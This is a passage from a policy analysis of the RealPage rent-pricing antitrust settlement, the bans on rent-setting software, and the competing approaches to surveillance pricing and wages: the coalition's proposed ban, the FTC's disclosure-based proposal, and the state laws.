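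The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a separate research and advocacy group, made a more fundamental criticism in a public comment that February. It pointed out that landlords may still enter data they have gathered themselves about competitors, and that an ambiguous definition might let RealPage keep using all its customers' data. The group thought the stricter reading more likely, but wanted the wording fixed.

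Open Markets also objects that RealPage's recommendations could raise rents even if the company used no private data. Suppose RealPage recommended a 20 percent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord, knowing that the others had probably received the same advice, could safely raise rents by 10 percent. RealPage would have raised the market rent even though no landlord accepted its recommendation. The settlement deals mainly with data, and the group saw nothing in it that would prevent this.

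The Justice Department received eight comments on the settlement and stood by it in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement, Dixon reported on May 19 in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). In July the department proposed stricter terms for the landlord Willow Bridge. Under those terms, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge could not use outside software that is trained on other landlords' data or that contains a rent floor tied to competitors' rents. It would apparently have to refuse software trained in the way that RealPage's settlement permits.

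The states have continued to pursue their claims. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's case was still active after the judge's approval. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, which they dispute, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Greystar and LivCor, another of the landlords, each agreed to pay nine states $7 million. Greystar manages more than 820,000 apartments, so its payment is too small to be the painful consequence Pincock had in mind.

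Renters will get more from their own class action in Tennessee. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not rule on whether they had broken the law.

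### How much did it raise rents?

The best-known estimate, published by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, is that coordination cost renters $70 a month for the average apartment priced with RealPage's software, or 4 percent of the rent. In six large metropolitan areas, the estimate was more than $100 a month. The estimated national total for 2023 was $3.8 billion, which implies about 4.5 million apartments. The class action settlements cover seven years but total less than a tenth of the estimated cost for 2023 alone.

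The council first estimated how readily renters leave when rents go up. It then calculated how far above cost landlords would set rents if everyone using the same program priced as a single company, and how far if each priced alone. The $70 is the difference between those two amounts, so the estimate depends on the assumption that landlords were coordinating.

The council relied for evidence of coordination on a study by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim of the Wharton School, who analyzed detailed data on rents and occupancy. A landlord who sets rents alone has to worry about every tenant who might leave. If landlords set rents together, a tenant who moves to another building using the same software is no loss to the group, so they can charge more. Calder-Wang and Kim found that joint pricing fit the rents better than independent pricing did.

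They also found support for one of RealPage's defenses, that its software finds the market rent faster. Rents in buildings using it rose more than rents elsewhere in good times but also fell more in bad times. That is hard to reconcile with RealPage's boast that its product finds chances to raise rents even in a falling market. But the finding does not clear the company, because software can respond quickly to demand and still keep rents too high on average.

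RealPage's other main defense is that landlords are free to refuse its recommendations. It said in 2024 that they accepted them less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. That rate doesn't settle the matter, because a landlord who trims a recommended $50 increase to $40 has refused the recommendation but still been influenced by it. The rate does cast some doubt on the $70 estimate, which assumes that landlords set rents as a single company would. The council calls its total a lower bound because it leaves out buildings without the software, whose owners can also charge more when their competitors do. But the true cost could be lower if many landlords ignored the advice.

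RealPage also blames high rents on a housing shortage and says that fewer than 10 percent of American rentals use its software, as Justia reported. According to the council, at least 10 percent of all rentals use it, but the share is nearly a quarter for apartments in buildings with five or more units, which is the market in question. RealPage is largely right about the shortage, and the council itself calls undersupply the root cause of high housing costs. Pincock notes that rents rose about 35 percent between 2019 and 2024. A 4 percent effect would explain only about 15 percent of that rise in the buildings concerned, even if all the coordination had begun after 2019, and RealPage was selling the software before then. Callaci may be right that ending the coordination would lower rents, but it would probably save renters a modest amount rather than solve the housing crisis.

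### Bans on rent-setting software

Several governments have legislated without waiting for the courts. In 2024, San Francisco banned software that uses competitors' nonpublic data to set rents, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis passed similar laws. Colorado's legislature passed a statewide ban in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May, arguing that it could also take away useful tools for identifying vacant apartments. New York enacted a ban that October.

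New York's law is broader than the RealPage settlement because it also covers software that coordinates rents using public data. That partly addresses the American Antitrust Institute's objection about shared pricing rules, but the law could also cover a program that only collects public listings for a landlord. RealPage sued Berkeley, California, over its ban in April 2025 and New York in November, claiming in both cases that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. The claim is weakest where the software pools competitors' confidential data, because free speech has never been a defense for people who fix prices by talking. It is stronger where a law forbids advice based on public rents.

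## Should personalized pricing be banned, or is disclosure enough?

A ban on shared rent software does not stop a seller that acts alone from charging each customer a different price. Lawmakers' two main options for dealing with that seller are to ban personalized pricing or to allow it if the seller discloses it to the buyer. Open Markets has endorsed a ban.

### The ban that Open Markets backed

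The AI Now Institute's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* calls on state legislatures to stop companies from using surveillance data to set a price or a wage for an individual. Open Markets and eleven other groups co-published it in February 2025 with the law professors Veena Dubal and Zephyr Teachout. Under the proposal, a shopper who sued would not have to prove that the company had market power, or that the practice harmed competition or fell harder on a protected group such as older people. Existing antitrust and discrimination laws often require that kind of proof, and the company holds most of the evidence.

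The ban would still allow openly advertised discounts for seniors, cost-of-living adjustments to pay, and dynamic pricing based on market conditions or costs. The coalition would count fees and other terms that affect what the buyer pays as part of the price, so that companies couldn't personalize those instead. A company would have to prove that it qualified for any exception a state allowed, such as using a credit report to decide on a loan. State attorneys general could sue, and so could individuals, who could collect damages set by statute, since few people would go to court over an extra 80 cents for milk.

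The weak point of the coalition's proposed ban is its definition of what to prohibit. In an endnote, the coalition says the ban should mainly target first-degree discrimination, which means charging each person the most they will pay, and should exclude group discounts and rewards for repeat purchases. But sellers can rarely work out the most that one person will pay. The "rushed parent" in the FTC staff's example is a category of customer, and a shop that charged all rushed parents an extra dollar could say it was setting a group price, much as it might for students.

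The coalition reasonably answers that a student discount is open about who gets it and needs little personal data. Shoppers don't know that the rushed-parent category exists, let alone that they are in it. If that is the difference, a statute's coverage should depend on secrecy and the use of surveillance data. A statute that covered only first-degree price discrimination could miss much of what pricing software does.

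### Pay set from workers' data

The coalition is at least as worried about surveillance wages, meaning pay that a company sets using personal data about the worker. Suppose a delivery app offers the same trip to two couriers, neither of whom sees the other's offer. One has accepted nearly every offer this week, so the app offers her $7. The other usually turns down low offers, so it offers him $10.

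The coalition considers this more harmful than personalized prices because it is often harder to leave a job than to walk away from a purchase. Its ban would protect contractors as well as employees, since companies classify many gig workers as contractors. It would also count scheduling as a term that affects pay. Otherwise an employer could keep a worker's hourly rate the same but cut their shifts.

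The evidence on wages is incomplete. Software sets pay for millions of people, including Uber and Lyft drivers, but that alone does not make the pay personalized. The coalition says only that "there is reason to think" those companies use intimate data to find the least a driver will accept. Its most striking example is from Japan, where IBM began using a program called a compensation advisor in 2019. The workers' union found that its members averaged 63.6 percent on the performance scores used for bonuses, compared with 100 percent for other employees. Those figures don't show whether the program or the managers using it caused the gap. Still, a gap across a whole union is better evidence of retaliation than Wired's one bad month on Facebook.

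### Consent, and Lynn's own remedy

The coalition never argues at length against a disclosure rule, but its criticisms of existing law show its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can require a business to tell people when it uses their credit report, and sometimes to get their permission, but the business may then treat them differently. State privacy laws often let people opt out only when one company shares data with another, so a large retailer could keep setting prices from its own records. The coalition also says that companies usually hide their practices, which would make a missing notice hard to detect.

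Consent means least when refusing would hurt the person being asked. For example, a courier who learns that the app has personalized her pay can only take the $7 it offers or lose the trip.

Lynn also thinks that transparency is useful but not enough. In his 2023 testimony, he welcomed the transparency that a Senate bill would bring to advertising markets but called the bill insufficient. Open Markets takes a similar position on prices. In an August 2026 issue of *The Corner Newsletter* about World Cup tickets, it complained that there was no national policy against such pricing and said that the need for transparency was growing.

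Lynn's own remedy would require gatekeepers to treat everyone equally. It differs from the coalition's ban in whom it binds and protects. A neighborhood shop that personalized its prices would break the ban but not Lynn's rule, because its customers can go elsewhere. If Amazon charged one lamp seller higher fees than another for the same service, it would break Lynn's rule even if it had used no personal data. The ban would not help that seller, because it protects consumers and workers. Both rules would prohibit Amazon from personalizing a shopper's price.

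### What the FTC proposed

The federal government has moved toward disclosure. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators (Warner, Hawley and colleagues, 2025) asked the FTC to reopen its study of surveillance pricing, bring cases and write rules. The agency responded in August 2026 with the *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which is milder than a rule.

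The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A shopper who sees a price on a store's website reasonably assumes that everyone else sees the same one. If the store personalizes the price without saying so, the FTC would regard the silence as a likely violation, because a shopper who knew could have used a private browser window or gone to another store. The proposal targets markets where people expect a common price, and treats insurance and loans differently because those prices have to reflect each customer's risk.

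A seller would have to state clearly that the price is personalized, what the personalization is based on and what types of data it used. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. But a store could probably satisfy the agency by disclosing, accurately and completely, that it had estimated the buyer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases on the same account, a practice Lynn objects to.

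The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalized pricing in all circumstances. It can still challenge a particular practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. For example, the FTC says it would raise concerns if, without adequate disclosure, a ride app charged more because data suggest the passenger has a medical emergency, or a retailer charged a recent crime victim more for security cameras.

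A notice would do little for someone who urgently needs to get to a hospital. By the FTC's own test, a surcharge on that person looks unfair even if it is fully disclosed. But in a footnote, the FTC declines for now to say whether any fully disclosed practice is unfair. A company that posts the notice would be safer from a deception claim, but the FTC could still act against it.

The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and later extended the comment period to September 25, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final statement would not be binding, and the agency would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken the law. But the statement could still have influence, because courts and state enforcers often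 look to such statements when deciding what is unfair or deceptive, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026).

Open Markets sent the FTC a comment letter in September. Its announcement, *OMI Urges FTC to Crack Down on Surveillance Pricing*, called on the agency to use the full extent of the law, but the footnote leaves open how far the law extends. EPIC, a privacy group that co-published the 2025 proposal, joined other consumer groups in asking the agency to treat surveillance pricing as an unfair practice, which could allow it to act even against companies that disclose the practice. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* likewise calls for limits on harmful uses of personal data and more control for consumers.

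### State laws and a bag of coffee

New York chose disclosure. Since November 2025, sellers there that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price have generally had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The label does not show which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down, so buyers learn less from it than they would from the FTC's version.

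Other states have passed bans, mostly for a limited range of goods. Maryland's, which covers grocery stores, was the first, adopted in April 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me*. New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act forbids sellers to use personal data to set or vary the prices of groceries and certain household goods. Connecticut also restricts the practice, and the law firm O'Melveny lists California, Illinois and Pennsylvania among the states considering laws. Colorado's legislature came closest to the coalition's proposal by passing an economy-wide ban on surveillance pricing and wage-setting, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in 2026.

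How much a ban achieves can depend on whether it exempts loyalty discounts. Suppose a supermarket raises the list price of coffee from $10 to $12 and sends personalized discounts to members of its loyalty program. Eli, who has started shopping elsewhere, gets $3 off and pays $9. Dana, who buys the coffee every week, gets $1 off and pays $11. The store can say it gave both a loyalty discount, yet Dana now pays $1 more than she used to and $2 more than Eli.

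Maryland's ban might not help Dana. In *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing*, Hepner and Nguyen (2026) complain that the law exempts loyalty programs without defining them, and also exempts promotional offers, temporary discounts and subscriptions. The law also prevents consumers from suing. Lee Hepner is a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, another co-publisher of the 2025 proposal, and Stephanie Nguyen was the FTC's chief technologist.

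They would protect only "bona fide" discounts, which a store advertises publicly and offers to every eligible customer on the same terms. A free bag for anyone who buys nine would qualify, but the coupons for Dana and Eli would not. Under the FTC's proposal, the store could keep the coupons if it clearly explained how it had set them. Telling Dana that $11 was a reward for her loyalty could count as deception.

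The outcome is less certain under the coalition's proposal, because its endnote exempts rewards for repeat purchases from the ban. The store would argue that both coupons were rewards based on members' past purchases. Dana could reply that the store had chosen her discount by predicting what she would tolerate. Under the coalition's rules, the store would have to prove that it qualified for any exception. Hepner and Nguyen's definition would settle the matter faster, since a court would only have to decide whether the store had published the terms and followed them.

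### Lost discounts

The most common objection to a ban is that it would take away discounts. According to Hepner and Nguyen, Polis said in his veto letter that the Colorado bill might threaten companies' ability to offer lower prices. Hepner and Nguyen reply that a personalized discount is just a personalized price by another name. If a company charges people between $2 and $10 for the same toothbrush, someone who pays $9.99 has technically received a lower price. This is a good reason not to exempt everything a company calls a discount, but it does not show that nobody gains from personalized pricing. Eli, for example, pays $1 less than the old price of coffee and would probably lose that saving under a ban.

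*Fine Print for Every Price* (Gilman 2026) offers better evidence for the objection than Polis's veto does. Daniel Gilman, who formerly worked at the FTC, writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is often skeptical of regulation. He cites a study of a European ride-hailing platform by Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues. They found that, compared with uniform pricing, personalized pricing slightly lowered average prices, expanded the market by up to 7.6 percent and left 62.5 percent of consumers better off. Consumers as a whole were still slightly worse off, because the platform charged more to those least sensitive to price.

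Dubé and Misra found much the same pattern at ZipRecruiter, a quite different business. Gilman asks whether such a result is bad. Someone who cares mainly about how many people benefit, or about customers who could not otherwise afford the product, might reasonably say it isn't.

The FTC says that consumers become less likely to benefit as personalized pricing grows more sophisticated, but according to Gilman, none of the papers the agency cites reports that result. Dubé and Misra's simulations with finer data support him.

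Hepner and Nguyen answer that people would rather have equal prices. They cite a poll in which 72 percent of voters said they would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone were offered the same price. In August 2026 Hepner also told a Senate committee that, in a poll by his own organization, about 78 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike supported new laws to curb surveillance pricing. Respondents did not have to give up an actual discount, so these figures probably overstate how much people would sacrifice. But they suggest that many Americans share Lynn's view that unequal treatment is objectionable even when it saves some people money.

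### Missing evidence and unread notices

NetChoice, a technology trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, objects even to disclosure. It asked the FTC to withdraw its proposal, arguing that the agency lacks evidence of "a widespread problem", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). NetChoice has a point, since the FTC itself says the extent of personalized pricing is not well understood and its effects on consumers are unclear. The coalition behind the 2025 proposal also says the practice is hard to measure, and blames the secrecy of the software.

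Secrecy may explain why outsiders have found little evidence of personalized pricing, but it doesn't show that the practice is common. NetChoice's objection is therefore stronger against an economy-wide ban, which could forbid discounts that help people to stop a practice that may be rare. The objection is weaker against disclosure, because mandatory notices would help show how common personalized pricing is, and few companies would have to post them if few use it.

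Gilman doubts that the notices would tell shoppers much. An average supermarket stocks more than 31,000 products. He asks whether a sign at the entrance would have to describe all the data and algorithms behind their prices, and whether anyone would read it. He adds that shoppers already see the price of milk before paying and can check other stores on their phones. He exaggerates the burden, since the FTC asks for the basis of the price and the types of data, not how the model works. But people do ignore routine notices, and a store could post a vague one everywhere to be safe.

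Many supporters of tougher rules also think notices are inadequate, but they conclude that the FTC should do more, not less. One example is Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026). Even an honest and prominent notice would leave out what other people are paying. Dana could read that the store had used her purchase history to price her coffee and still not know that Eli paid $9. Notices would therefore not resolve Lynn's complaint about the loss of public prices.

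A stronger disclosure rule could require the store to show its lowest current price beside the personalized one. Neither New York's law nor the FTC's proposal requires this. Gilman also warns that some disclosures could make it easier for rivals to fix prices. If shops compete, seeing the lower price would give Dana a reason to complain or shop elsewhere. If she had to buy through a gatekeeper, she would know that she was paying $2 more than Eli but could do little about it.
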